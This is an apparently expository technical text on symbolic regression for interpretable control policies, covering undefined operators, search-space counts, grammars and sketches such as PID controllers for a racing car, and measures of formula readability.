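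PySR, a symbolic regression tool, tests programs only on the data. According to PySR's *Operators*, a user-defined operator must not crash on any real number but may return NaN ("not a number"), the standard marker for an undefined result, and the search then favors programs that are valid throughout the training data. *Discover Mathematical Laws from Data*, the documentation for the underlying engine, SymbolicRegression.jl, explains that in standard evaluation, a NaN or infinity at any step turns all of the program's outputs into NaN, even if it occurs for only one observation among thousands. But if a program is undefined only between the recorded observations, the problem goes undetected, as it does with a protected operator.

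### Truth values and numbers

Adding a truth value to a speed is wrong whatever the values are, unlike division, which fails only when the divisor is zero. Typed genetic programming prevents such type errors by labeling each input and output of every primitive as a number or a truth value. Crossover may swap two subtrees only if they return the same type.

Suppose the parents are if(θ > 0, 1, −1) and (10 × θ) + ω. If the computer picks the condition θ > 0 in the first parent, nothing in the second can replace it, because every part of the second returns a number. The computer has to choose another point. For example, it can replace the 1 with 10 × θ to get if(θ > 0, 10 × θ, −1), which is a valid program whether or not it fits the agent.

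Still stricter types can separate angles from angular velocities. The cart-pole formula 10θ + ω would then be illegal unless the constant 10 had a unit that converts an angle into an angular velocity. Types alone don't prevent division by zero, because 0 has the same type as other numbers.

PySR's built-in operators instead code truth values as numbers. The expression x > y returns 1 if true and 0 if false. The operator logical_and(x, y) returns 1 if both inputs are greater than 0, and 0 otherwise, while cond(x, y) returns y if x is greater than 0, and 0 otherwise. Any operator can therefore take any other operator's output as input, so ω + (θ > 0) is a valid program. It adds 1 to ω when the pole leans right.

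That can be handy. The cart-pole rule from *BASIL* becomes

2 × logical_and(θ > −0.02, ω > −0.30) − 1

which has 11 nodes, one more than with "and" and if-then-else. But the coding is easy to misread. Many programming languages count every number except 0 as true, whereas for PySR −1 is false. The program logical_and(θ, ω) therefore tests whether the pole is leaning right and moving right, which someone used to those languages could take for a test of whether it is leaning and moving at all.

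### Leaving the operator out

Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026), in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, looked for inputs that would make a levitating magnet, steered by a neural network, violate its specification. They trained a second network to predict how the whole system moves, distilled that network into formulas, and ran an optimizer on the formulas to find a violation. The optimizer could try states far from the recorded ones, and a single step to a state where a logarithm or square root was undefined risked a crash. They could not guarantee that the optimizer would avoid such states, so they left both operators out and searched with +, −, ×, ÷, the exponential, sine and cosine.

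Kötz and colleagues kept division, which is not safe either. This makes some sense, since a logarithm fails for half of all numbers, while division fails only when the denominator is exactly 0. But division still produces spikes when the denominator is close to 0, and they also discarded any formula that was numerically unstable in simulation.

Leaving an operator out is easy to explain, because every symbol in the result keeps its ordinary meaning. However, the search can no longer find formulas that need that operator. The best HIV treatment formula of Maes and colleagues, √E′ / ln(T₁′), uses both of the operators that Kötz and colleagues dropped. Cell concentrations are never negative, so dropping them in that task would have excluded a good formula to prevent an error that hardly ever arises.

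### A condition missing from the formula

*Discovering symbolic policies with deep reinforcement learning*, whose search looked for formulas that earn a high reward, contains this policy for the mountain car:

a = −0.62 / log(s₂)

Here s₂ is the car's velocity, which stays between −0.07 and 0.07 in this task, and positive actions push to the right. At s₂ = 0.01 the logarithm is about −4.61 and the push is 0.13, and at s₂ = 0.07 the push is 0.23. When the car rolls left, s₂ is negative and the logarithm has no real value. The evaluation program turns undefined actions into 0, so the car coasts.

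The policy therefore contains a rule that the formula omits: push only when moving right. This reading is an inference from the published formula and the evaluation rule. It makes physical sense, since a gentle push on every rightward swing builds up momentum, as it does for a child on a swing. It also differs from the one-node policy of Hein and colleagues, which pushes in both directions. Written out, the rule is

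if(s₂ > 0, −0.62 / log(s₂), 0)

which has nine nodes instead of four. Part of the formula's brevity comes from the evaluation program.

Under other rules the same four nodes give other policies:

| Treatment of undefined results | Action at s₂ = 0.07 | Action at s₂ = −0.07 |
|---|---|---|
| Undefined actions become 0 | 0.23 | 0 |
| ε-rules for ÷ and log | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Analytic quotient, with the ε-rule for log | −0.22 | −0.22 |
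| PySR's standard evaluation, if the record includes leftward motion | none, program invalid | none, program invalid |
| Interval arithmetic, velocities from −0.07 to 0.07 | none, program rejected | none, program rejected |

With the ε-rules, the car never gets out of the valley. The push always points right and depends only on the car's speed, so each leftward swing loses the energy that the rightward swing gained.

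Even spelling out the condition is not enough in PySR. The program cond(s₂, −0.62 / log(s₂)) looks equivalent, but the computer evaluates the logarithm before cond can discard it, and a single leftward velocity makes the entire output NaN. A version that works is

cond(s₂, −0.62 / log(max(s₂, 0.000001)))

It takes eight nodes, two of them only to keep the logarithm away from numbers whose result the program never uses.

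## How the operator set and its grammar determine the size of the search

A reader can skip over the two nodes that guard the logarithm, but they make that last program much harder to find because each extra node multiplies the number of possible programs.

### Counting programs

Suppose first that every primitive takes two inputs, as +, −, × and ÷ do. A tree with n such primitives has n + 1 leaves, and the number of shapes it can take is the Catalan number

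Cₙ = (2n)! / (n! × (n + 1)!)

For n = 1 to 5 this gives 1, 2, 5, 14 and 42. Any of the |F| primitives can go at each branching point and any of the |T| terminals at each leaf, so the number of trees is

Cₙ · |F|ⁿ · |T|ⁿ⁺¹

The cart-pole agent observes four variables, and a fifth terminal can stand for a constant whose value the computer fits afterward. With these five terminals, four primitives and n = 5, there are 42 × 1,024 × 15,625 = 672 million trees. Each of the other rows in the table raises the number of terminals, the number of primitives or n.

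| Primitives | Terminals | Primitives used in the tree (n) | Trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 672 million |
| 8 | 5 | 5 | 21.5 billion |
| 4 | 10 | 5 | 43.0 billion |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 42.2 billion |

Doubling the number of terminals enlarges the search more than doubling the number of primitives, because a tree has one more leaf than it has branching points. With the 180 past readings that Hein and colleagues gave their programs for the industrial plant as terminals, the count in the first row would be about 1.5 × 10¹⁸.

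Most operator sets also contain primitives with one input, such as the logarithm. Let t be the number of terminals, u the number of one-input primitives and b the number of two-input primitives, and let Nₖ be the number of trees with exactly k nodes. Then

N₁ = t

Nₖ = u · Nₖ₋₁ + b · (N₁Nₖ₋₂ + N₂Nₖ₋₃ + … + Nₖ₋₂N₁)

In a program tree of k > 1 nodes, the top node is either a one-input primitive above a single tree of k − 1 nodes, or a two-input primitive above two trees with k − 1 nodes between them. With t = 2 terminals, u = 1 one-input primitive and b = 5 two-input primitives, there are N₂ = 2 trees of two nodes and N₃ = 1 × 2 + 5 × (2 × 2) = 22 trees of three nodes. By k = 10 the count is 3.4 million. If-then-else adds a similar sum over three smaller trees. A search that distinguishes truth values from numbers needs a separate count for each type, and the totals are smaller.

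An agent that takes several actions at once needs a program for each. If there are S possible programs for one action, there are Sᵈ combinations for d actions, so both exponents in the formula above are multiplied by d. With 672 million programs per action, two actions give 4.5 × 10¹⁷ combinations, and a robot with eight motors has about 4 × 10⁷⁰. A search that copies recorded actions can avoid this growth by fitting one action at a time, since the error for steering doesn't depend on the program for acceleration. But a search that scores whole laps has to evaluate the programs together, because good steering depends on the speed of the car.

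Symbolic regression is NP-hard, as Roy, Dey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Probabilistic Symbolic Regression for Equation Discovery via Operator-Induced and Regularized Symbolic Forests*, so no algorithm can solve every case efficiently unless P = NP.

### Removing duplicates

Many of these trees are the same formula written differently. Swapping the inputs of + or × changes the tree but not its value, so a tree with five such primitives can have up to 2⁵ = 32 equivalent forms from swaps alone.

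Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2022), in *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression*, use this to search without any randomness. Their program works in four steps:

1. It lists the possible tree shapes as strings of 0, 1 and 2, where each digit is the number of inputs of a node. For four nodes there are 81 strings, and only 1110, 1200, 2010 and 2100 describe a tree.
2. It fills each shape with every combination of primitives and terminals.
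3. It removes duplicates with computer algebra.
4. It fits the constants of each remaining formula to the data, from up to 30 random starting points in their examples.

Besides formulas with swapped inputs, the third step also matches factored and expanded forms, and formulas that differ only in how they use their constants. For example, e^c × x and c² × x are duplicates because fitting c gives the same slope in both. The program also keeps c + x and drops c₁ + c₂ + x. If the fits succeed, the method is guaranteed to find the best formula the set allows at each size.

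Bartlett and colleagues tried a set with one variable, a constant, the reciprocal, the four arithmetic operations and powers, in trees of up to ten nodes. The recurrence gives 4.1 million trees. They report 5.2 million, probably because their program adds extra forms, such as 2x for x + x. Removing duplicates left 134,234 formulas. They compare this count with a naive estimate of 168 million lists of symbols, but with eight symbols there are 8¹⁰, or 1.07 billion, lists of length ten alone.

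The number of unique formulas depends on how well the simplification method detects equivalent ones. Kronberger, Olivetti de Franca and colleagues (2024), in *The Inefficiency of Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression*, used a stronger method on practically the same set and found 80,407 unique formulas up to ten nodes and 1,083,803 up to twelve. By the recurrence, that is about 51 trees per formula at ten nodes and 157 at twelve. Their list of the best formulas contains several pairs that differ only in a sign, so the method still missed some duplicates.

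Twelve nodes is near the practical limit. With one input variable, listing the formulas took between five and ten hours on one processor core, and fitting their constants to a single data set took about five days on 320 cores. With the four cart-pole variables, even the ten-node limit allows 322 million trees, up from 4.1 million with one variable.

Kronberger and colleagues checked genetic programming against a complete list of unique formulas. They ran a simple genetic programming system 50 times on each of two data sets, friction in rough pipes and accelerations in galaxies, with a population of 100 for 250 generations. When formulas were limited to ten or twelve nodes, the system never found the best one for either data set. Only 10 to 20 percent of the expressions it tried in the pipe runs were unique. Expressions such as c₁ + c₂, which simplify to a constant, made up about half of each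 generation. Half the runs reached an easy accuracy target after about 600 expressions, compared with about 100 for random draws from the list.

The comparison favors random search, which was given the list of unique formulas and fitted each one thoroughly. When Kronberger and colleagues counted calculations instead of expressions, genetic programming was much faster. It also wasted less effort at a limit of 20 nodes, where it found longer but better formulas for the pipe data than any with 12. Operon, a stronger genetic programming system, repeated expressions about as often on the pipe data. *Improving Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression with Equality Graphs* describes a remedy, a data structure that lets a search check whether it has already visited an expression or an equivalent one.

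Policies that choose the action with the best score have even more duplicates than formulas do, because doubling every score or taking its exponential doesn't change the choice. Comparing the policies' decisions on sampled states, as Maes and colleagues did, also detects these duplicates.

### How one-input primitives skew the search

In *Optimal inflationary potentials*, Sousa, Bartlett and colleagues (2023) ran the same exhaustive search with two operator sets to find the energy function behind inflation, a burst of expansion in the very early universe. Both sets have one variable, φ, and a constant.

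| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| One-input primitives | reciprocal, exp, log, sin, √, square, cube | reciprocal, exp, log |
| Two-input primitives | +, −, ×, ÷ | +, −, ×, ÷, power |
| Trees with exactly eight nodes | 10.6 million | 0.69 million |
| Share that are pure chains | 16 percent | 0.6 percent |

The last two rows follow from the recurrence. Set A has three more primitives than Set B and 15 times as many eight-node trees. Sousa and colleagues could search only up to eight nodes with Set A, but could go further with Set B. But a larger set can also shorten the target. Tanh takes two nodes, counting its input, if it is in the set, and 13 if the search has to build it from exponentials.

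A pure chain applies only one-input primitives to a single terminal, as in sin(exp(√φ)). Chains are common in Set A because seven of its eleven primitives take one input. They are poor candidates for policies because each can use at most one observation, and half of the chains in this example use none because their terminal is the constant.

The same thing happens when the first population is drawn in genetic programming. In one common method, the computer draws primitives at random until each branch reaches a set depth, then adds terminals. A tree of depth four has 16 leaves if every primitive takes two inputs, but with Set A it has 3.5 on average, and about one tree in six is a chain. Drawing one-input primitives less often would correct this.

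Kronberger and colleagues cite work by Daida and others showing that genetic programming visits some tree shapes much more often than others, and succeeds less often when the solution has an unusual shape. In *Exhaustive Canonical Skeletons Generation*, Morales and Ekárt (2026) describe a related problem in the random formulas used to train neural networks for symbolic regression. Different random trees often simplify to the same few simple forms, so those forms appear too often in the training data.

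Even without random sampling, a chain can win. The top formula in both of Sousa and colleagues' searches was

e^(−e^(e^(e^φ)))

which is a reciprocal and four exponentials on top of φ. It resembles no inflation theory that anyone had proposed. Their score favored it partly because it has no constants to fit and uses few different symbols. They then added a preference for combinations of operators that appear in published theories, and the winner for Set A became c₁ × (c₂ + (log φ)²). With Set B, an unusual formula with the variable in an exponent still won.

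### Experiments on the choice of primitives

Few experiments have varied the operator set while holding everything else fixed. Wang and Soule (2004) wrote in *How to Choose Appropriate Function Sets for Gentic Programming* that there had been no systematic studies. They tested several sets on each of their problems and found that operators fall into groups of equivalents, and that the best set has one operator from each group. If so, adding cosine to a set that already has sine should help little.

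Later tests on 43 regression problems fit this advice. Koza's protected division and exponentiation made programs less accurate on new data, even when the experimenters used separate validation data to choose the final program. The analytic quotient, which replaces division with a smooth function, did about as well on average as a sine primitive. Operator sets with both did better on both training and new data.

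*Guiding function set selection in genetic programming based on fitness landscape analysis* (2013) tries to predict which operator set will work by measuring autocorrelation, which is how similar the scores of neighboring programs are as the computer changes a program step by step. On many regression problems, autocorrelation was strongly related to how well a set performed. That makes sense, since selection helps only if small changes to a good program tend to produce another good one.

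The choice of operator set matters less if a search can define a sub-program once and reuse it. Woodward (2004), in *Function Set Independent Genetic Programming*, argues that with such sub-programs, the length of a solution differs between sets by at most a fixed constant. For example, a chain of three conditions using the arithmetic replacement for if-then-else took 92 nodes when each formula was written out in full. Defining the replacement once takes 14 nodes and using it three times takes ten, for a total of 24. The constant can still be large compared with a program short enough to read.

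Recent applied work often chooses operators by trial and error. In *A study on healthcare expenditure in Italian regions via Symbolic Regression* (2026), the final set was {+, −, ×, ÷, √}, because adding logarithms or exponentials gave worse results and less readable formulas. The larger search could be the reason, since any formula built from the smaller set can also be built from the larger one. However, the paper gives no numbers for the rejected sets.

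Comparing two operator sets requires many runs with each, because a difference between single runs may be due to chance. *CMBolic* (2026), which fits formulas to calculations of the cosmic microwave background, reports that repeated runs with identical settings differed more than runs with slightly different settings.

### Limits on nesting

A grammar can make the search smaller without removing any primitives, by restricting where each may appear.

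The simplest rule forbids one-input primitives inside other one-input primitives. Applied to the eight-node trees of Set A, it reduces 10.6 million to about 339,000, a factor of 31. That is fewer than Set B allows, although all eleven primitives remain. But a leading theory of inflation, the Starobinsky potential, has the form

c × (1 − e^(−kφ))²

with an exponential inside a square. Under the rule, a search could reach it only by multiplying the bracket by itself, which takes several more nodes.

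Finer rules apply to particular pairs. PySR lets users set how often one primitive may occur inside another. Cox, Grundler and Li (2026), in *Symbolic Regression for Interpretable Emulation of Proton Collective Flow*, used this to fit formulas to simulated collisions of atomic nuclei. Their set had the four arithmetic operations and the second, third and fourth powers, with these limits:

| Outer power | Powers allowed inside |
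|---|---|
| Fourth | none |
| Third | one square |
| Second | one square, cube and fourth power |

By their account, this keeps nested powers to the eighth order or lower. It also leaves fewer ways to write the same high power.

Cox and colleagues' formulas matched neural networks at predicting particle flow from the properties of nuclear matter, but did worse in the reverse direction, at recovering the matter's resistance to compression. One possible reason they give is that their operator set, which can express only ratios of polynomials, doesn't suit that relation. If so, changing the rules for nesting operators wouldn't fix the problem, because those rules can't add a missing operator.

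The search in *CMBolic* allowed cosine because cosine improved precision, but rejected any formula with one trigonometric function inside another. It also rejected waves much shorter than the range of the data, which can pass through recorded points and swing wildly between them. A nesting limit alone wouldn't exclude these waves, because cos(500x) has no nesting.

Morales and Ekárt wrote a grammar that produces each form only once. Every formula is a sum of products, and each factor is either a polynomial or a one-input primitive applied to another such sum. They allow 18 one-input primitives, but a formula can contain at most two, nested at most two deep. The terms appear in a fixed order, so the grammar produces exp + sin but never sin + exp. The search also abandons a branch as soon as its expression can be simplified algebraically, as with ln(eˣ). The grammar covers formulas with one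 variable, which they intend as building blocks for formulas with several.

### A sketch for a racing driver

A grammar can also express a person's guess about what the answer looks like. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) call this kind of grammar a sketch and use one to find programs that drive a simulated car in TORCS, an open-source racing game. The driver reads 29 sensors and sets the acceleration and steering.

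Their policy language has constants, variables and basic operators, plus two primitives, peek and fold, that work on a sensor's history. peek(h, −1) returns the latest reading in the history h, and peek(h, −2) returns the one before. fold combines the readings in a history, so fold(+, h) adds them up. In the racing experiments, fold covers only the latest five readings.

The sketch restricts this language to a standard device from engineering, the PID controller, which pushes a sensor reading toward a target ε. The letters stand for proportional, integral and derivative, the three quantities it adds up:

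P = ε − latest reading

I = sum of (ε − reading) over the last five readings

D = previous reading − latest reading

C = c₁P + c₂I + c₃D

P responds to the current error, I to an error that persists, and D to how fast the reading is changing. A program E is then either one controller or a choice between programs:

E → C, or if B then E else E

The condition B is either a test of whether a weighted sum of the latest readings is above zero, or several such tests joined with "and" or "or". The search still has to find the sensors, the constants, the conditions and the number of branches.

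The sketch makes the search far smaller. A single controller has at most 29³ = 24,389 choices of sensors, even if P, I and D can each use a different one, and then only the constants remain to be fitted. By comparison, there are about 3 × 10²⁶ trees with ten arithmetic operations over the same 29 sensors and a constant.

Here is the program that the search found for acceleration on Aalborg, the harder of two training tracks, with r for the engine speed:

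3.97 × (ε − r) + 0.01 × (sum of the last five values of ε − r) + 48.79 × (previous r − r)

The target ε is 0.44 if the car's position is between −0.001 and 0.001, and 0.40 otherwise. The position is 0 in the middle of the track and runs from −1 at one edge to 1 at the other. The steering program is a single controller that pushes the position toward 0. Together, the two programs use two of the 29 sensors.

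### A neural guide, and the states it never visits

Verma and colleagues wanted a program that drives well, but small changes to a program can change its lap time erratically. They therefore trained a neural network to drive first and used it as a guide. For most of the search, the computer compares a program's actions with the network's, which is a smoother target than the reward for a whole lap:

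distance = Σ |program's action − network's action|, over a set of recorded histories

The search then runs as follows:

1. The network drives a lap, and the computer records what it observed and did.
2. The computer lists program structures that fit the sketch, shorter ones first, and fits their constants so that they act like the network. It test-drives a pool of good imitators and keeps the one with the highest reward.
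3. That program drives a lap. The computer records the observations it meets, asks the network what it would have done in each case, and adds the answers to the record.
4. The computer removes parts of the program, regrows them by the rules of the sketch, refits the constants and keeps the variant closest to the network.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the reward stops improving.

The third step, input augmentation, adds observations from situations that the network avoids but an imperfect copy will sooner or later reach, along with the network's output for each. For example, a network that drives well never heads straight for a wall, so a record of its own laps can't show how to recover from doing so.

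This works because a network can answer questions about any observation. It wouldn't be possible with a fixed record of, say, an animal's behavior.

### Which restriction mattered

Verma and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to find out which were needed. The table gives average lap times in minutes and seconds. A dash means that twelve hours of searching produced no program that could finish the race.

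| Driver | CG-Speedway-1 | Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0:54.27 | 1:49.66 |
| Full method | 1:01.56 | 2:38.87 |
| No conditionals | 1:01.60 | 2:45.13 |
| No neural guide | 2:07.09 | – |
| No input augmentation | – | – |
| No sketch | – | – |

The restriction to PID controllers was essential, because without the sketch that imposes it, the search never found a program that could complete a lap. Switching between controllers added little. Programs without conditionals were 0.04 seconds slower on the easy track and about 6 seconds, or 4 percent, slower on Aalborg, and Verma and colleagues treat differences of less than a second as a tie.

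The acceleration program's condition holds only while the car is within a thousandth of the track's half-width from the middle, which can't be often. Even then, it raises the output by only about 0.16. On CG-Speedway-1, the condition was ten times narrower. In practice the program has little more than one mode of driving, though a reader might think it has two.

The ablation without the sketch doesn't show which restriction mattered, because it removed the PID form and the limits on program size and operators all at once. A looser sketch, such as weighted sums of recent readings, might also have worked, but Verma and colleagues didn't try one. A longer search without the sketch might have succeeded too.

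The guide was useful only with input augmentation. On CG-Speedway-1, a search with no guide found a slow program that finished, but a search that imitated only the network's own laps, without augmentation, found no program that finished.

The sketch also determined how the programs drive. The network's steering varied about four times as much as the programs', measured by the standard deviation over a race. The programs are readable and can drive the car, but they are weak evidence about how the network drives, because any program built from the sketch looks like a set of PID controllers whether or not the network works in a similar way.

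On three simpler tasks, the sketch played no reported role and results were mixed. On mountain car, the best version of the method passed the threshold at which the task counts as solved. On cart-pole, it averaged 183 points out of 200, just below the threshold of 195. One of the cart-pole programs uses memory in a surprising way:

if fold(+, position) − latest ω > 0, push left; otherwise push right

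It compares the pole's angular velocity with the sum of recent cart positions and never uses the pole's angle.

### Searching without a guide

A network used as a guide for programs to imitate may act in ways that no program in the language can match. PROPEL, a follow-up method from 2019, keeps the guide but trains it to stay close to what the programs can express (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2025, *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*).

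Qiu and Zhu (2022), in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning without Oracles*, dropped the guide and learned from reward alone. Their grammar is even smaller:

E → C, or if B then C else E

Here B tests a weighted sum of the inputs, and C can be a weighted sum, a PID controller or a mixture of ready-made skills. The computer runs all programs up to a depth limit at once, as a weighted mixture, instead of trying them one by one. Training alternates between adjusting the constants in the programs and adjusting the weights on the grammar's choices. At the end, the computer keeps the choice with the largest weight at each point and retrains the constants. The computation needed to run the mixture can still grow exponentially with the depth limit.

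Gradient training needs smooth functions, so Qiu and Zhu replaced the sharp conditional with a blend:

σ(B) × C + (1 − σ(B)) × E

The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when B = 0. If B = 0.5, the agent does 62 percent of the first action and 38 percent of the second, whereas a reader who takes "if" literally would expect only the first.

In one maze example, a simulated four-legged robot learned a program with three branches that mix the skills "up", "down", "left" and "right". The program shows how the robot picks its route but not how it moves its legs, because each skill is a trained neural network.

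### Do restricted programs transfer better?

Verma and colleagues found that their programs could drive on tracks not used in training, while the network crashed on all four. They credited the sketch with making the programs more general. The programs also worked better with faulty sensors. When the two sensors they rely on failed half the time, the programs drove 1,976 meters on CG-Speedway-1 before crashing, compared with 21 meters for the network.

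Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the programs transferred because they drove slowly. The network had learned on tracks where it could drive fast, and new tracks had sharper turns. They trained new networks with a reward that gave half as much weight to speed along the track. The table compares lap times and shows in brackets how many networks finished.

| Track | Program | Original network | Cautious networks |
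|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| CG Track 2 | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 (10 of 13) |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 (9 of 13) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine 2 | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 (4 of 4) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 (4 of 4) |

Most of the cautious networks transferred, so transfer doesn't require a program. On Aalborg they were faster than the program. But learning was unreliable. 17 of 30 networks trained on CG-Speedway-1 and 11 of 15 trained on Aalborg failed on their own training track, and the table leaves them out. Rajabpour and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, that the programs would stop transferring if a better search made them faster on the training tracks.

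A second experiment suggests that the terminals matter. In Karel, a robot moves around a grid, and earlier researchers had found that programs learned on small grids worked better on large ones than neural networks did. The programs could sense only the cells next to the robot, whereas some of the networks received the entire grid as input. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network the same limited input as the programs, plus its own last action. After training on grids of at most 12 × 12 cells, it had a perfect score on 100 × 100 grids in four of five tasks, compared with two for the programs.

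The results on a parking task were less clear. Two of 30 programs got out of all 100 tight test spaces, and none of 15 networks did, but the programs averaged a 16 percent success rate and the networks 18 percent.

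## Measuring how readable a program is

A search for programs that are both accurate and readable needs a measure of each. Searches measure accuracy by how closely the program agrees with the agent or how much reward the program earns. Most measure readability by counting the nodes of the expression tree. Aldeia and de França (2024), in *Interpretability in Symbolic Regression*, call size a vague notion of interpretability that suits only methods that return formulas.

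Node counts identify the least readable programs, since hardly anyone can follow a formula of 300 nodes. They are less useful for comparing short programs. The formulas 10 × θ and 9.98374 × θ both have three nodes, and so do θ + ω and θ ÷ ω, although most people find the first of each pair easier to understand.

### Weights for different primitives

One remedy is to charge more for some primitives than for others. Hein and colleagues took their weights from Eureqa, a commercial symbolic regression program:

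| Node | Weight |
|---|---|
| Variable or constant | 1 |
| +, −, × | 1 |
| ÷ | 2 |
| and, or | 4 |
| tanh, abs | 4 |
| if-then-else | 5 |

A program's complexity is the sum of the weights of its nodes. The formula 10θ + ω has five nodes and a complexity of 5, while tanh(20θ) has fewer nodes (four) but a higher complexity (7).

Hein and colleagues point out that the experts who will receive the policies can set the weights in advance, based on which operations they will accept. For example, an engineer who works with motors that saturate might give tanh a lower weight. In their experiments, Hein and colleagues took the weights from the software and did not check them against readers' judgments.

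They also used the weights to show how far a neural network is from a readable formula. Besides the cart-pole network's 2,471, they give complexities of 1,581 for the mountain car network and 43,617 for the three networks that run the simulated industrial plant. These numbers are high partly because the networks are written as trees. A tree can't reuse a result, so the cart-pole network's first hidden layer has to be written out again for each of the ten units in the second. By a rough count, those ten copies make up about 2,100 of its 2,471. A notation with named intermediate results would need the layer only once, though the network would still be unreadable.

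### A survey of formula readers

Virgolin and colleagues estimated the weights from people's answers instead. They generated 1,000 random formulas, represented as trees of depth at most four, from four variables, a few constants and the operations +, −, ×, ÷, power, square root, sine and cosine. They then prepared two kinds of multiple-choice questions, 1,000 of each, with four options per question.

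The first kind of question tests simulatability, or whether a person can work out what a model will output. One example gives the formula (5x₁ + 1)/cos(x₂ − 3.14) with x₁ = 8 and x₂ = 6.28, and asks which of −410, −41, 410 and −20.5 is closest to the result. The numerator is 41 and the cosine of 3.14 is almost −1, so the answer is −41. Other questions ask for the graph that matches a formula.

The second kind tests decomposability, or whether a person can make sense of a model's parts. These questions ask how a formula behaves as one variable changes. One example asks whether 5√sin(x − 3.14) is bounded and always defined for x between −1 and 1. It is bounded but not always defined, because the sine is negative for positive x and so has no real square root.

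Virgolin and colleagues recruited respondents through their own universities, Reddit and Twitter. In about five weeks, 334 people answered eight questions each, four of each kind, for a total of 2,672 answers. They also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 4.

To turn the answers into a score, Virgolin and colleagues described each formula by four numbers:

- ℓ, its size in nodes
- n_o, the number of operations
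- n_nao, the number of operations that are not arithmetic, such as sine
- n_naoc, the number of consecutive compositions of non-arithmetic operations, as when a sine acts directly on a cosine.

They pooled the answers for all formulas with the same four numbers and dropped any pool with fewer than ten answers, which left 73 samples. The readability of a sample was the share of correct answers times the average confidence, with confidence rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If 80 percent of answers were right and the average confidence was two-thirds, the readability was 53 percent. A weighted sum fitted to the 73 samples gave

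readability = 79.1 − 0.2ℓ − 0.5n_o − 3.4n_nao − 4.5n_naoc

The cart-pole formula 10θ + ω has five nodes, two operations and no non-arithmetic operations, so it scores 79.1 − 1.0 − 1.0 = 77.1. The formula sin(sin(sin θ)) has only four nodes, but all three of its operations are non-arithmetic and two of them act directly on the result of another, so it scores 79.1 − 0.8 − 1.5 − 10.2 − 9.0 = 57.6.

Adding an arithmetic operation, with the extra leaf it needs, lowers the score by 0.9 points. Adding a sine lowers it by 4.1, or by 8.6 if the sine is next to another non-arithmetic operation. The largest arithmetic formula that fits in a tree of depth four has 31 nodes and scores 65.4, which is better than the three nested sines. That ranking is debatable, because the nested sines take only three keystrokes to evaluate on a calculator.

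The score is a rough guide. When Virgolin and colleagues left out each sample in turn and predicted it from the rest, the test R² was 0.545, so the four numbers accounted for about half of the variation. They weighted the two kinds of question equally and did not separate experts from beginners because there were too few respondents. The fourth number is also ambiguous, because a later paper from the same group describes it as the maximum length of consecutive compositions rather than the number of compositions. For sin(cos x) + sin(cos y), counting the compositions gives 2 and a score of 52.6, while using the maximum length would give 1 and a score of 57.1.

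### What the score changed in a search

Virgolin and colleagues then used the score in genetic programming. One version searched for programs with low error and a high readability score, and the other for programs with low error and few nodes. Each ran 50 times on 13 data sets, with a population of 1,000 programs over 100 generations.

Among the more accurate programs on the front, those found using the readability score had significantly lower error on new data for nine of the 13 data sets. Their formulas were often slightly longer, but had fewer non-arithmetic operations and less nesting. Minimizing the number of nodes can favor a sine or an exponential, because one such node can replace several arithmetic ones.

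Virgolin and colleagues had not expected the score to improve accuracy. They think it did because the score depends on four numbers rather than one, so more programs survive and the population stays diverse. If so, the gain in accuracy is not evidence that the score measures readability, since another measure with several components might have worked just as well. They also did not ask a new group of readers to judge the evolved formulas, but inspected some themselves and called them arguably more interpretable.

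The search also allowed larger trees than the survey had covered, up to 100 nodes, and included the exponential and the logarithm, which did not appear in any survey question. The score assigns both the same reading difficulty as a sine.

A single score may be the wrong target. In *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation (ML-PIE)*, Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2021) let the user shape the measure while the search runs. The computer shows two formulas from the current population, and the user clicks on the more readable one. A small neural network trained on these clicks estimates the readability of every other formula from the four numbers in the survey, the number of constants and the number of different variables. The computer chooses to show the formulas whose estimates are least certain.

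In tests with 61 participants, the learned estimates could differ greatly from person to person. Participants also tended to prefer formulas found using these estimates to those found using a standard measure.

### Rules and equations on one scale

The survey formulas had no comparisons, "and", "or", or if-then-else. The survey therefore didn't test whether a rule is easier to read than an equation, which is one of the first things anyone choosing an operator set would want to know.

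Weighted counts assign a number to both, but they favor equations. The table compares four programs, where w is the weight of the primitive >. Hein and colleagues include > in their operator set but give no weight for it.

| Program | Nodes | Eureqa weights | Survey score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × θ + ω | 5 | 5 | 77.1 |
| tanh(20 × θ) | 4 | 7 | 73.9 |
| if(θ > 0, 1, −1) | 6 | 9 + w | 76.9 or 65.6 |
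| if(θ > −0.02 and ω > −0.30, 1, −1) | 10 | 15 + 2w | 75.1 or 48.0 |

Whatever w is, tanh(20θ) counts as simpler than the rule "push right if the pole leans right, otherwise left". Many readers would probably disagree, because they can predict what the rule will do by seeing which way the pole leans, whereas predicting the output of tanh(20θ) requires knowing the shape of tanh. The two are also only roughly equivalent, since tanh(20θ) gives 0.76 instead of 1 at θ = 0.05.

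The last column applies the survey score to programs it was not fitted to. For the rules, the higher number comes from counting >, "and" and if-then-else as arithmetic, and the lower number from counting them as non-arithmetic. The simple rule scores better than tanh(20θ) under one choice and worse under the other, and the survey answers give no evidence about which choice is right.

People may find rules easier to follow than their size suggests. To work out the action for one observation, a reader has to carry out every operation in an equation, but needs only the branch that applies in a chain of conditions. The total number of nodes is therefore a better guide to how hard the whole policy is to understand than to how hard it is to predict one action.

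### Measures without human raters

Kohler and colleagues based their measure of readability on the work of running a program. They distilled neural network policies into four classes of program: linear formulas, decision trees, oblique decision trees and small neural networks. Each condition in an ordinary decision tree compares one input with a constant, while an oblique tree can compare a weighted sum of inputs. For each program, they then measured how long a computer takes to choose an action and how many bytes the program occupies.

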